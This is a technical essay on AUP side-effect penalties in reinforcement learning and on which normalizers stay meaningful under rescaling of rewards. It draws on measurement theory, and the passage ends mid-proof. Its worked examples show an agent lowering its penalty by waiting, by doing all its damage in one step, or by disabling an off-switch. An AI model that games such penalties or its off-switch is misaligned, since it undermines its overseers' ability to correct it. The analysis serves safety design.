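# Safety penalties on rescalable reward and value functions: which normalizations stay meaningful

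## Value functions, penalties and types of scale

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from rewards. Its designers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Reward functions often leave things out. A factory robot rewarded only for finished parts has no reason to avoid damaging the machinery. The designers can correct the reward function once they notice, but by then the machinery may be beyond repair.

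Some methods keep the imperfect reward function and subtract a penalty for large effects on the world. It is difficult to measure "large" without a list of everything that might go wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures an effect by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue goals other than the one it has. In the paper's small grid environments, using five randomly generated reward functions as the other goals was enough to steer the agent away from side effects such as wedging a crate into a corner.

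The agent weighs this penalty against the reward for its task, but the size of the penalty depends in part on arbitrary choices. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the goal, but it doubles every penalty computed from those rewards. Designers can try to remove this dependence by dividing the penalty by another quantity, called a normalizer. With a poor normalizer, the penalty still depends on arbitrary choices, or penalties can't be compared between states where the agent can attain much and states where it can attain little. A poor normalizer can also let the agent shrink the penalty by changing the normalizer's value while doing the same damage.

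### Value and the no-op

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives the reward R(s,a) and moves to a next state, possibly by chance. Later rewards count for less: the discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The agent maximizes the expectation of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. V(s), the value of a state, is the highest expectation the agent can reach from s. Q(s,a) is the highest it can reach if it takes action a first and chooses freely afterwards, so V(s) is the largest of the Q-values at s. One of the available actions is the no-op, written ∅, which means doing nothing for one step.

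Picture a robot in a workshop with ten tools. An auxiliary reward function, one that the robot has no instruction to maximize, pays at every step the share of the ten tools in working order. Tools neither break by themselves nor get repaired, and γ is 0.9. If the robot does nothing, all ten tools go on working and the auxiliary value is

Q(s,∅) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The robot's task is to cut a steel plate, which earns a primary reward of 1 but permanently ruins two of the tools. From then on the auxiliary function gives 0.8 per step, so Q(s,a) = 8. No action has a higher auxiliary value than leaving the tools alone, so V(s) is also 10.

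### The penalty

For a single auxiliary function, the AUP penalty compares acting with doing nothing for one step:

penalty(s,a) = |Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅)|

Cutting the plate has a penalty of |8 − 10| = 2, and the no-op always has a penalty of 0. The absolute value makes gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize that gain.

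The agent then maximizes a corrected reward, whose general form is

R(s,a) − λ · penalty(s,a) / normalizer.

Here R is the primary reward function, and the coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues add up the penalties from a set of auxiliary functions, each of which may have its own unit, but one function is enough to show the basic problem.

Suppose first that there is no normalizer, which amounts to dividing by 1, and that λ is 0.4. Cutting the plate earns 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and doing nothing earns 0, so the robot cuts. Now suppose a colleague rewrites the auxiliary function to return the percentage of working tools instead of the share. The values become 1,000 and 800, the penalty becomes 200, and cutting earns 1 − 80 = −79, so the robot leaves the plate alone. Its choice changes even though the damage is the same two tools and both versions of the function rank every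 possible future of the workshop in the same order.

### Changing the unit and the zero

Going from shares to percentages changes the unit. A designer can also move the zero, for instance by giving a reward of 0 for each working tool and −0.1 for each broken one, which subtracts 1 from the original function. Together, the two changes replace R with cR + b, where c is any positive number and b is any number. This is called a positive affine transformation.

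Its effect on values takes one line to derive. Take any course of action that goes on for ever and yields the rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. Its discounted sum under the new function is

(cR₀ + b) + γ(cR₁ + b) + γ²(cR₂ + b) + … = c(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …) + b(1 + γ + γ² + …)

and the last bracket equals 1/(1 − γ). The added amount b/(1 − γ) is the same whatever the agent does, and multiplying by c changes no ranking, so the best policy stays the best. Therefore

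Q′(s,a) = cQ(s,a) + b/(1 − γ),

and V changes in the same way. Turner and colleagues use this identity to prove that the raw penalty grows by exactly the factor c. The constant cancels, because it sits in both of the values that the penalty subtracts. In the workshop, scoring broken tools means c = 1 and b = −1, which moves every value by −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Doing nothing is now worth 0 and cutting is worth −2. The difference is still 2.

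### Tasks that end

The derivation assumed that the task never ends. If it stops after T steps, the constant b contributes b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T, and the agent can often influence T. The constant then gives the agent an incentive to prolong the task if b is positive and to end it sooner if b is negative.

When γ is close to 1, adding even a small constant to the reward at every step can change values considerably. In the grid environments of Turner and colleagues, γ was 0.996, and in most of them the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which ended the episode. If 0.1 were added to the reward at every step, wandering forever would be worth 25, since 1/(1 − 0.996) is 250, while stepping onto an adjacent goal would be worth 1.1. Any shift above about 0.004 per step would make the agent avoid the goal instead of seeking it. The actual episodes stopped after twenty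 steps, which would reduce the value of wandering to about 1.9, still more than 1.1.

Penalties based on auxiliary values can also change with the way the reward is described. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual convention that a terminal state leads only back to itself and gives zero reward forever. Suppose the workshop robot can close the workshop permanently, with all ten tools intact on the last day. Under the original function, closing it is worth 1, for the last step, and doing nothing is worth 10, so the penalty is 9. Under the function that counts broken tools, both are worth 0, so there is no penalty. Switching from the first function to the second would therefore remove all protection against closing the workshop, even though both describe the same concern for tools.

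One could restore the invariance by also adding b to the reward after the task ends. But this correction is needed because the zero point is not arbitrary in a task that can end, where a reward of 0 is as good as the task being over. Skalse and colleagues impose a matching restriction on potential shaping, a wider class of harmless reward changes that includes the constant shift as its simplest case. They require the shaping function to be zero at terminal states.

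Tasks without a natural break are called continuing tasks, and the others are episodic. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports that researchers have studied modern algorithms extensively in episodic tasks and much less in continuing ones. The exception for episodic tasks therefore covers a large part of existing experiments.

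### Interval scales and ratio scales

Psychologists faced the same problem before reinforcement learning existed. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement as any assignment of numerals by rule and argued that the useful question is which transformations of the numerals preserve the information they carry. These permissible transformations define the type of scale.

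Lengths can be rescaled only by multiplication, as in converting inches to feet. Adding three to every length is not allowed, because the zero point of length is not a convention. Stevens called this type of scale a ratio scale. Everyday temperature scales can also be shifted. Centigrade and Fahrenheit differ in both the size of the degree and the position of zero, so converting between them takes an equation of the form x′ = ax + b. This type is called an interval scale. Looser types include the ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, on which only the order counts. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add a stricter type, the absolute scale, which allows no rescaling, and give the number of people in a room as an example.

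Suppes and Zinnes also gave a test of meaningfulness to go with the scale types. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it. They use temperature as an example. If today's maximum is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, the ratio is 1.10, but in Centigrade the same maximums are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. Whether today was "1.1 times as hot" therefore depends on the scale. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. If the maximums on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 of the second in either Fahrenheit or Centigrade.

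The second statement stays meaningful because subtraction removes the zero point. If x and y become ax + b and ay + b, their difference becomes a(x − y), and b cancels. Differences on an interval scale therefore form a ratio scale. In Stevens's example, one period of time can be twice as long as another, but it is meaningless to call one date twice another.

Utility, the number that decision theorists use for how much an agent wants an outcome, has an arbitrary zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the construction that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts with two outcomes, one better than the other, and assigns them utilities of 0 and 1. The utility of any outcome between them is found from a lottery over the two that the agent considers exactly as good as that outcome. If the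 lottery gives the better one with probability 0.2, the outcome has utility 0.2. Provided the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms (they must be complete and transitive, among other things), this method yields a utility function that is unique except for the two numbers assigned at the start, which set the zero and the unit.

The same is true of value functions, because an agent that maximizes an expected sum of rewards ranks gambles over futures as the construction requires. Suppose the robot could also wreck all ten tools at once, an outcome with auxiliary value 0. By the auxiliary function alone, ending up at 8 for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of 10 and a 20 percent chance of 0. If we score broken tools instead, the three values become −2, 0 and −10, and the equally good gamble still has an 80 percent chance of the best outcome. The gambles determine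 a ratio of differences, here (8 − 0)/(10 − 0), but not the plain ratio of the two values, which changes from 8/10 to −2/0.

| Quantity in the workshop | Original number | After R becomes cR + b, in a task without end | Type of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cutting the plate | 8 | 8c + 10b | interval |
| Loss of value from cutting the plate | 2 | 2c | ratio |
| That loss divided by the loss from wrecking all ten tools | 0.2 | 0.2 | absolute |

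Economists long argued over how much such differences mean. Utilities derived from choices between lotteries describe a person's choices under risk, and they may not match a scale of how strongly that person prefers one thing to another. *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice* recalls the heated debates and gives conditions under which the two define the same interval scale. The question matters less for a penalty on an artificial agent, because the penalty uses differences in expected reward. These have a definite size once the unit is fixed, whether or not they measure intensity of preference.

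In episodic tasks, when the end of the task supplies a fixed zero, values can no longer be shifted by a constant, and in this respect they behave like lengths. A statement such as "cutting the plate loses a fifth of the attainable value" can then be definitely true or false, but only relative to the value of having finished the task.

### Why the normalizer has to carry the unit

The raw penalty is a difference of values, so it lies on a ratio scale. Its zero is not arbitrary, because an action has zero penalty when it leaves the auxiliary value where doing nothing would have left it. It is meaningful to say that one action has twice the penalty of another, but not that the penalty is 2. It is also not meaningful to say that the penalty outweighs the reward, because the primary reward has a different unit. Suppes and Zinnes discuss the parallel case of adding a person's weight to their height.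 By their test, the claim that the two sum to some constant is not meaningful, because one can convert pounds to kilograms while keeping height in inches, and no new constant will make the equation hold again.

They also explain that an equation such as y = αx, with x and y on separate ratio scales, is meaningful if the constant α may change with the units. The coefficient λ can change in this way. Without a normalizer, λ is the amount of primary reward exchanged for each unit of auxiliary value. The robot that refused to cut the plate under the percentage scoring would have cut it if someone had lowered λ from 0.4 to 0.004. Adjusting λ with the units keeps the behaviour the same, but λ then has no interpretation apart from one particular auxiliary function.

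A normalizer is supposed to make that bookkeeping unnecessary. Write P for the raw penalty and N for the normalizer. Replacing the auxiliary function R by cR + b turns P into cP and N into some new number N′. For the quotient to stay the same we need

cP/N′ = P/N, and therefore N′ = cN,

for every positive c and every b, wherever P is not zero. So N must grow with the unit and ignore the zero. No fixed number does that, since a fixed number stays put while the penalty grows by c. A penalty can be free of units only if its normalizer carries the same unit, and the normalizer must therefore come from the auxiliary function itself: from the values, or at least from the rewards that they sum.

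A normalizer must scale with the reward's unit, but it must also not depend on where the reward's zero is set. If every reward is multiplied by c and shifted by b, the value Q(s,∅) changes from N to cN + b/(1 − γ), so it scales with the unit but still depends on the arbitrary zero. A difference between two values meets both requirements because the shift cancels. In the workshop, the value of doing nothing and the difference between doing nothing and wrecking every tool are both 10. If the reward scores broken tools instead, the value of doing nothing becomes 0, while the difference remains 10.

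Normalization also makes λ simpler to interpret. Because P/N is a pure number, λ is an amount of primary reward and needs adjusting only when the unit of the primary reward changes. Turner and colleagues also prove that multiplying both the primary reward and λ by c leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

A drawback is that values at the current state change as the agent moves. If N is 10 in one state and 20 in another, the penalty for losing two tools is 0.2λ in the first and 0.1λ in the second, so an agent that can reach the second state before doing the damage has a reason to go there. Replacing N with a fixed number would remove this incentive, but that number would not rescale with the values.

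### What a critic of Stevens would dispute

Statisticians have objected to Stevens's work on scales since the 1950s, chiefly to his rule that the type of scale decides which statistics a researcher may compute. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) collected the objections in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They argue that the type of scale is not a fixed property of the numbers but depends on the question and on what else one knows. In their example, guests at a reception received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared the number with her own to see whether she had won, which treats it as a label. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people present, which treats it as a count. One of the two authors, who held ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which treats the numbers as an order.

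The objection has some force in the workshop example. Anyone who knows that the auxiliary reward is the share of tools that work can correctly read 8/10 as meaning that cutting the plate destroys a fifth of the tools. But this reading depends on knowing what a reward of zero means, which the goal alone does not determine. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards at random from the range between 0 and 1, where zero has no particular meaning.

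Velleman and Wilkinson also argue, reasonably, that meaningfulness is a matter of degree. If a designer knows the proper zero of the workshop reward to within 0.1 per step, then the values are uncertain by 1 in either direction, and the ratio of 8 to 10 lies between 0.78 and 0.82, which may well be good enough. They add that forbidden statistics often turn out to be useful in practice. Similarly, the planning version of AUP behaved as intended in all five test environments even though it divides by a sum of values.

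Michell (1997) argues that Stevens was too permissive, because counting any rule-governed assignment of numerals as measurement excused psychologists from the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is quantitative. Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the scale types are too coarse, because researchers often know more than the order of their data but less than the exact intervals. Rizza (2025) replies that recent assessments of this sort have cut measurement theory off from the scientific work that gave rise to it. Little of this debate applies to reward functions, because a discounted sum of rewards is a quantity by definition and algebra alone determines which transformations preserve its optimal policies.

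The mathematical psychologist Louis Guttman held that data analysis requires no permission, only a statement of what one is trying to minimize. A safety penalty can similarly be tested by what the agent does, and the percentage scoring fails that test without any appeal to Stevens. Larroulet Philippi cites Michell's earlier argument that the issue was always valid inference and that "meaningful" is an unhelpful word for it. In the workshop, the invalid inference is to conclude from a penalty of 2 that the plate is worth cutting, when a penalty of 200 would have described the same two broken tools.

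## Dividing the penalty by the value of doing nothing

In their experiments, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the auxiliary value that the agent keeps if it does nothing for one step. With auxiliary functions R₁ to Rₙ, and Qᵢ for the values under Rᵢ, their normalizer is

N(s) = Q₁(s,∅) + Q₂(s,∅) + … + Qₙ(s,∅),

and the penalty above it is the matching sum of the differences |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|. With a single function, the quotient is an ordinary relative change. Cutting the steel plate takes the workshop's auxiliary value from 10 to 8, so the normalized penalty is 2/10 = 0.2.

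They say they want the penalty to be "roughly invariant to the absolute magnitude of the auxiliary Q-values", which they consider arbitrary, like the unit and zero of the rewards. They allow this normalizer only if all auxiliary rewards are positive, which keeps the denominator above zero. As an alternative, they suggest dividing by the penalty of some mild action.

The division removes the effect of changing units, as they wanted. With percentages instead of shares, the quotient is 200/1,000, which is still 0.2. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, give the same reason for using relative differences in economics: they are pure numbers, so economists can compare them between goods measured in different units. But their analysis covers only positive quantities on a ratio scale, such as prices, volumes and lengths. A price of zero means that something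 is free, whereas in a task without end the designer chooses arbitrarily where the zero of an auxiliary value goes.

### Adding a constant to the rewards

Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward in the workshop raises every value by 10. The loss from cutting the plate stays at 2, but the denominator moves:

| Added to every reward | Value of doing nothing | Value of cutting | Normalized penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
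| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 100 | 98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | undefined |
| −2 | −10 | −12 | −0.2 |

With λ = 6, the robot leaves the plate alone under the original function, since cutting earns 1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.2. After someone adds 1 to the auxiliary rewards, cutting earns 1 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the robot cuts. In general, adding b makes the normalized penalty 2/(10 + 10b), which can take any positive value depending on the choice of b > −1.

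Subtracting 1 gives the function that counts broken tools, which is a natural way to describe the same concern, but the division is then undefined. Subtracting 2 is worse because it makes the penalty negative, so the agent earns a bonus for damage. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such proposals, uses absolute values in the denominator. This turns the bonus back into a penalty of 0.2, but the penalty still depends on b.

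The requirement of positive rewards excludes only the last two rows of the table. A designer can make any reward function with a lowest value positive by adding a large enough constant, but infinitely many constants are large enough, and each gives a different penalty. The original workshop function narrowly breaks the requirement because its reward is 0 when all ten tools are broken, and from then on the normalizer is also zero.

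Turner later summarized the experiments online, and a reader objected that, because of the scaling term, adding a constant to all the utilities changes the AUP reward. The reader suggested either a normalization unaffected by such shifts or auxiliary goals that the designer has normalized in advance. Turner agreed, replying that the invariance proved in the paper holds only if the denominator is itself the penalty for some action, and that for the near term the choice was up to the designer. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still gives the same normalizer and the same reason for it.

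Normalizing the goals in advance works in a limited sense. A designer can subtract a function's lowest reward and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest rewards, which makes functions that differ only in unit and zero identical. But the penalty then depends on the worst situation the function covers, whether or not the agent can bring it about. Suppose the workshop function also assigns −9 to a fire in the building, which the robot cannot start. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the reward per step is still 1 with ten working tools, but 0.98 with eight. The values become 10 and 9.8, and the penalty for ruining two tools drops from 0.2 to 0.02.

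### States with much and little to lose

Suppose for now that the zero is fixed and meaningful. The division then determines how losses in different states compare. An action that destroys 5 units of auxiliary value has a normalized penalty of 0.5 in a state where doing nothing is worth 10, and 0.05 in a state where it is worth 100.

Whether that is right depends on why the designer cares about the loss. If the tools are a stock that the workshop draws on, losing two out of ten is much worse than losing two out of a hundred. If each tool belongs to a different person, the two losses are equally bad. The baseline normalizer commits the designer to relative change in every state. In *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020), Brauen, Erpf and Wasem point out that both absolute and relative change can be of limited use for comparing changes at different scales, even once the unit is fixed, and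 look for an indicator that combines the two.

Dividing by the value of doing nothing also caps the penalty for destruction. If no auxiliary value can be negative, an action that lowers values can't remove more than Q(s,∅), so its normalized penalty is at most 1, or λ after weighting. The same holds for a sum of several functions, because each loss is at most the corresponding term of the denominator. A robot with λ = 0.67 that earns 1 for cutting the plate would cut it even if this ruined all ten tools in the workshop, or all thousand in a larger one, because 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 is more than it gets for doing nothing.

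In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein recommended nearly the reverse. They bounded the utility of the task but not the penalty for impact, so that no success at the task could make up for a very large impact. With a ceiling on the penalty, the designer has to set λ above the most the agent could gain from its primary reward. That is possible if the gain has a known limit, but preventing catastrophes then depends entirely on λ, and the ceiling also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. After someone adds 9 to every reward, wrecking all ten tools lowers the value from 100 to 90 and incurs a penalty of only 0.1λ.

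Because the exchange rate differs between states, the agent can sometimes get a better one by waiting. Suppose every working tool, old or new, gives a reward of 0.1 per step, and a delivery of ninety more tools will arrive in twenty steps. Doing nothing is now worth about 20.9, mostly because of the delivery. Cutting the plate still loses 2, so the normalized penalty is 0.096. After the delivery, doing nothing is worth 100 and the penalty falls to 0.02. With λ at 12, cutting yields −0.15 now and 0.76 after the delivery. Waiting incurs no penalty, so the robot waits for the delivery and then cuts the plate, ruining the same two tools.

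Two tools do matter less to a workshop with a hundred, which might justify this behavior. But the robot would behave the same way even if the new tools couldn't do the old ones' work.

When the value of doing nothing is small, small errors in estimating it become important. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent that learns its auxiliary values by trial and error eventually arrives at the correct AUP reward. The proof requires a denominator above zero in every state, and the bound on the error grows as the smallest denominator shrinks. In a workshop with ten tools, underestimating the value of doing nothing by 0.5 inflates the normalized penalty by about 5 percent, if the estimated loss is right. With only one tool left, the same error doubles the penalty.

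### Gradual and sudden change

The denominator changes when the agent acts, so the total penalty for a change depends on how the agent splits the change into steps. Suppose each step moves the auxiliary value to a new level, and doing nothing then keeps it there. The penalty for the next step is then calculated relative to that new level.

Raising the value from 10 to 100 in a single jump costs λ × 90/10 = 9λ. If the agent takes two steps with equal ratios, it goes from 10 to 31.6 and then to 100, each step costs 2.16λ, and the total is 4.32λ. With n such steps, every step multiplies the value by 10^(1/n), and the total is

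λ · n · (10^(1/n) − 1).

As n grows, this approaches λ ln 10, or about 2.3λ, because a very small rise dq from level q adds a penalty of λ dq/q, and these penalties sum to λ ln(100/10). On the way down, the sum is λ · n · (1 − 10^(−1/n)), which is 0.9λ for a single drop and increases toward the same limit as n grows.

| Number of steps | Rise from 10 to 100 | Fall from 100 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00λ | 0.90λ |
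| 2 | 4.32λ | 1.37λ |
| 10 | 2.59λ | 2.06λ |
| 100 | 2.33λ | 2.28λ |
| limit | 2.30λ | 2.30λ |

These totals leave out the discounting of later penalties, which makes any slow route somewhat cheaper than the table indicates.

Economists know the pattern from percentages. Tornqvist and colleagues mention that two successive increases of 5 percent make 10.25 percent, and that if one product costs 200 marks and another 250, the second is 25 percent more expensive than the first, but the first is only 20 percent cheaper than the second. They define a general indicator of relative change as a continuous function of two positive numbers that has the right sign, rises with the new value and does not depend on the unit. They then show that successive changes add up only if the indicator is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio. With any other indicator, the total depends on how one divides the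 change into steps.

A designer could follow their advice and replace the quotient with |ln Q(s,a) − ln Q(s,∅)|. A steady rise or fall in value would then incur the same total penalty at any pace. The penalty for losses would also have no ceiling, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the value approaches zero. But an agent could never finish a task whose end brings all auxiliary values to zero, since the penalty would be infinite. The penalty would also still depend on the arbitrary choice of zero. For cutting the plate, it would be 0.22λ under the original function and 0.02λ after someone adds 9 to the rewards.

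For losses, the robot can easily exploit the ordinary quotient. If it breaks all ten tools one after another, the penalties are λ/10, λ/9, λ/8 and so on up to λ, which add up to about 2.93λ. If it breaks them all at once, the penalty is only λ. A robot that expects to do a lot of damage therefore has a reason to do it in one action, which gives its designers the least time to step in.

An agent has less opportunity to reduce its penalty by making gains gradually than the table suggests, because attainable value already includes whatever the agent could bring about later. Suppose that the robot can order the ninety extra tools at any time and that they arrive one step later. Ordering now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91. Doing nothing for one step and then ordering is worth 1 + 0.9 × 91 = 82.9. The normalized penalty for ordering is therefore 8.1/82.9, or about 0.1, far below 9. Attainable value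 jumps from 10 to 100 only if the offer lapses when the robot ignores it, and climbing gradually at a lower penalty requires a series of unexpected offers of this kind. An agent with accurate auxiliary values can't plan on such offers, though one that poorly estimates what it will be able to attain might still climb step by step and incur the lower penalty.

Even where climbing is possible, it doesn't reduce the total penalty for a single act of destruction. Let p be the fraction of the current value that the act would destroy, so that acting immediately incurs a penalty of pλ. If the agent first multiplies the value by k, the penalty is at least λ ln k for the climb plus pλ/k for the act. The sum ln k + p/k equals p at k = 1 and increases from there, because its slope, (k − p)/k², is positive whenever k is greater than 1 and p is at most 1. Climbing can reduce the total penalty when the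 damage is repeated. If staff restore the tools after every accident and each accident destroys 5 units of value, six accidents at a level of 10 incur a total penalty of 3λ. Climbing to 100 in small steps and then having the same six accidents incurs 2.6λ. If other people raise the level, as with the delivery, the agent gets the smaller penalty for damage without incurring one for the climb.

### The gridworld experiments

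Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid environments, each built around one possible side effect. In Options, the direct way to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, a pacing human is in the way and disappears if the agent bumps into them. In Correction, the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch within two steps. In Offset, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting the vase back afterwards. In Interference, a pallet is already moving towards a human, and the test is whether the agent lets it continue.

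The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. For each trial, the researchers drew 30 random auxiliary functions, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. They set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. The agent learned the auxiliary values over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. A "model-free" version of AUP acted on these values directly and compared each action with a single step of inaction. The full version had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. It compared taking an action and then waiting with waiting the whole time.

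The researchers also tested three variants of AUP, each with one design choice changed. One used the starting state as the point of comparison, another used the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and the third penalized only decreases in value. For comparison, they ran a standard agent without a penalty, and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

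| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
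| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard agent | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase broke there. An agent that compares the world with its starting state blocks the pallet to keep things as they were. If the penalty counts only decreases, the agent isn't penalized for disabling the off-switch.

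Model-free AUP fails Correction because its penalty compares acting with waiting for only one step. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is still running. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The raw penalty is therefore 1 and the normalized penalty about 0.004, far too small to offset the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The planning version compares outcomes after the time of shutdown, when one branch is worth about 250 and the other 0. The published definition still uses the one-step value of 249 as the denominator, so the quotient is close to 1. If the denominator were computed over the same horizon as the penalty, it would be zero, because doing nothing in Correction leads to shutdown.

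All the AUP variants in the table divide the penalty by the value of doing nothing. The ablations vary the point of comparison, the kind of change that counts and the length of the look-ahead, but not the normalizer. The full version's five passes therefore show that the division is compatible with good behaviour in these environments, but not that it contributes to that behaviour.

The clearest evidence for the normalizer comes from varying λ. No model-free agent with λ above 1 ended an episode by reaching the goal, regardless of which auxiliary functions it had drawn. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for finishing is the sum of the auxiliary values the agent could otherwise have attained, which is N(s). Dividing by N(s) gives 1, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting. When λ is above 1, this reward is negative, and the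 agent does better by never reaching the goal. Without the division, the threshold would depend on the number of auxiliary functions and their rewards, and the researchers would have had to look for it separately in each environment.

Knowing the turning point helps with tuning. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, to avoid deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. In Options, agents with small values of λ began to cause side effects, so the useful settings lie between those values and 1. Naiff and Goel warn that this procedure assumes behaviour changes smoothly from safe but useless to useful but harmful, with a middle range that the designer can find. If that range is narrow or unstable, the designer may miss it, or may fail to notice effects that appear only much later.

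The same arithmetic shows how much damage the agent would accept. Suppose it can reach the goal only by first destroying a fraction p of its attainable value in one action. The penalty is pλ for the damage and λ for finishing, so, ignoring discounting and the small penalties for moving, the agent goes ahead if (1 + p)λ is less than 1. With λ at 0.67, it would give up almost half of what it could attain. With λ below 0.5, it would give up practically everything. The agent never faced this choice in the five environments, because in those with a goal cell it could either avoid the side effect on the way or, in Correction, do best by not reaching the goal.

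The turning point at 1 depends on the zero having a meaning, which it does in these environments because a finished episode yields no reward. So the reader's objection about added constants does not apply here in its simple form. But the researchers used the range from 0 to 1 only to draw random numbers, not to express how bad it is for the episode to end, and they kept it the same in every trial. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when the unit or the zero changes.

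We probably can't learn much from them about comparisons between states either. With γ at 0.996, walking a few cells to the one with the highest reward barely lowers the agent's return, so as long as the episode continues, the value of doing nothing should be nearly the same wherever the agent stands. Dividing by a nearly constant number amounts to choosing a different λ. At low values of γ, the agent's surroundings matter more, and the researchers found that it then received a substantial penalty just for moving. If γ is 0.5, for example, discounted rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 2, so a step that lowers auxiliary value by 0.5 has a normalized penalty of at least 0.25. At 0.996, the minimum is 0.002.

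A simple further test would be to draw the auxiliary rewards from the range between 9 and 10. The differences between states would stay the same, and so would the raw penalty for wedging the crate into the corner. But the value of doing nothing would be about ten times higher, so the normalized penalty for wedging the crate would be about a tenth of what it was. The penalty for finishing would still be exactly λ, because finishing brings any value to zero. The agent would therefore still refuse to finish when λ is just above 1, but as λ is lowered, it would start wedging the crate at a value about ten times as high as before. If side effects in Options currently first appear at a λ below 0.1, the range of useful settings would shrink. If they first appear at a higher λ, no setting would produce an agent that both finishes and leaves the crate alone.

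## Dividing the penalty by the effect of a reference action

Unlike the sum of baseline values, a difference between two values does not depend on the arbitrary zero of the auxiliary rewards, so a designer can remove that dependence by using a difference as the normalizer. One candidate is the penalty for some mild, well-understood action, so that every other penalty is expressed as a multiple of it. Turner proposed this in an online post, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), before *Conservative Agency*.

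### The paperclip as a unit

Turner wanted to give an agent a limited budget of impact, but thought it nearly impossible for people to work out a sensible number themselves. The proposed solution was a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. Sending the signal is the reference action, a_unit. At every step, the agent estimates what the signal would do to its attainable utilities and sets

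ImpactUnit = Penalty(h, a_unit),

where h is the history of actions and observations so far. It doesn't have to make the paperclip. The penalty resembles the later AUP penalty, but covers every computable utility function u with values between 0 and 1:

Penalty(h,a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |Q_u(h,a) − Q_u(h,∅)|

Here ℓ(u) is the length of a program that computes u, so simpler goals count for more. This is the "immediate" penalty, which compares attainable utilities right after the action. For the actions in a plan, Turner also computes a "long-term" penalty, which compares them after the agent has waited until the end of the plan, and suggests using the larger of the two. ImpactUnit always uses the immediate one. The agent then ranks plans by

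u′ = u − Σ Penalty(hₖ,aₖ) / (N · ImpactUnit),

where u is now its own utility function, the sum runs over the actions in the plan, and the whole number N is the budget. Since u can't exceed 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the agent never takes an action whose penalty is more than N paperclips' worth. N does the work of 1/λ.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent expects a human to switch it off, and disabling the off-switch has a raw penalty of 0.95. With N = 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the ImpactUnit were 1, the scaled penalty would be 0.95. Ignoring the penalties for later moves, an agent that could gain 1 by staying on would then disable the switch.

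### Why the unit and the zero cancel

In the notation of Turner and colleagues, with a single auxiliary function, the normalizer is

N(s) = |Q(s,mild) − Q(s,∅)|.

They prove that a penalty divided in this way is unaffected by changes of unit and zero. The result is part (a) of Proposition 1 in the paper. Replace every auxiliary reward function Rᵢ by cRᵢ + b, with the same c and b for all. The raw penalty for any action then grows by the factor c, because the constant cancels in each difference. This applies to the mild action too, so

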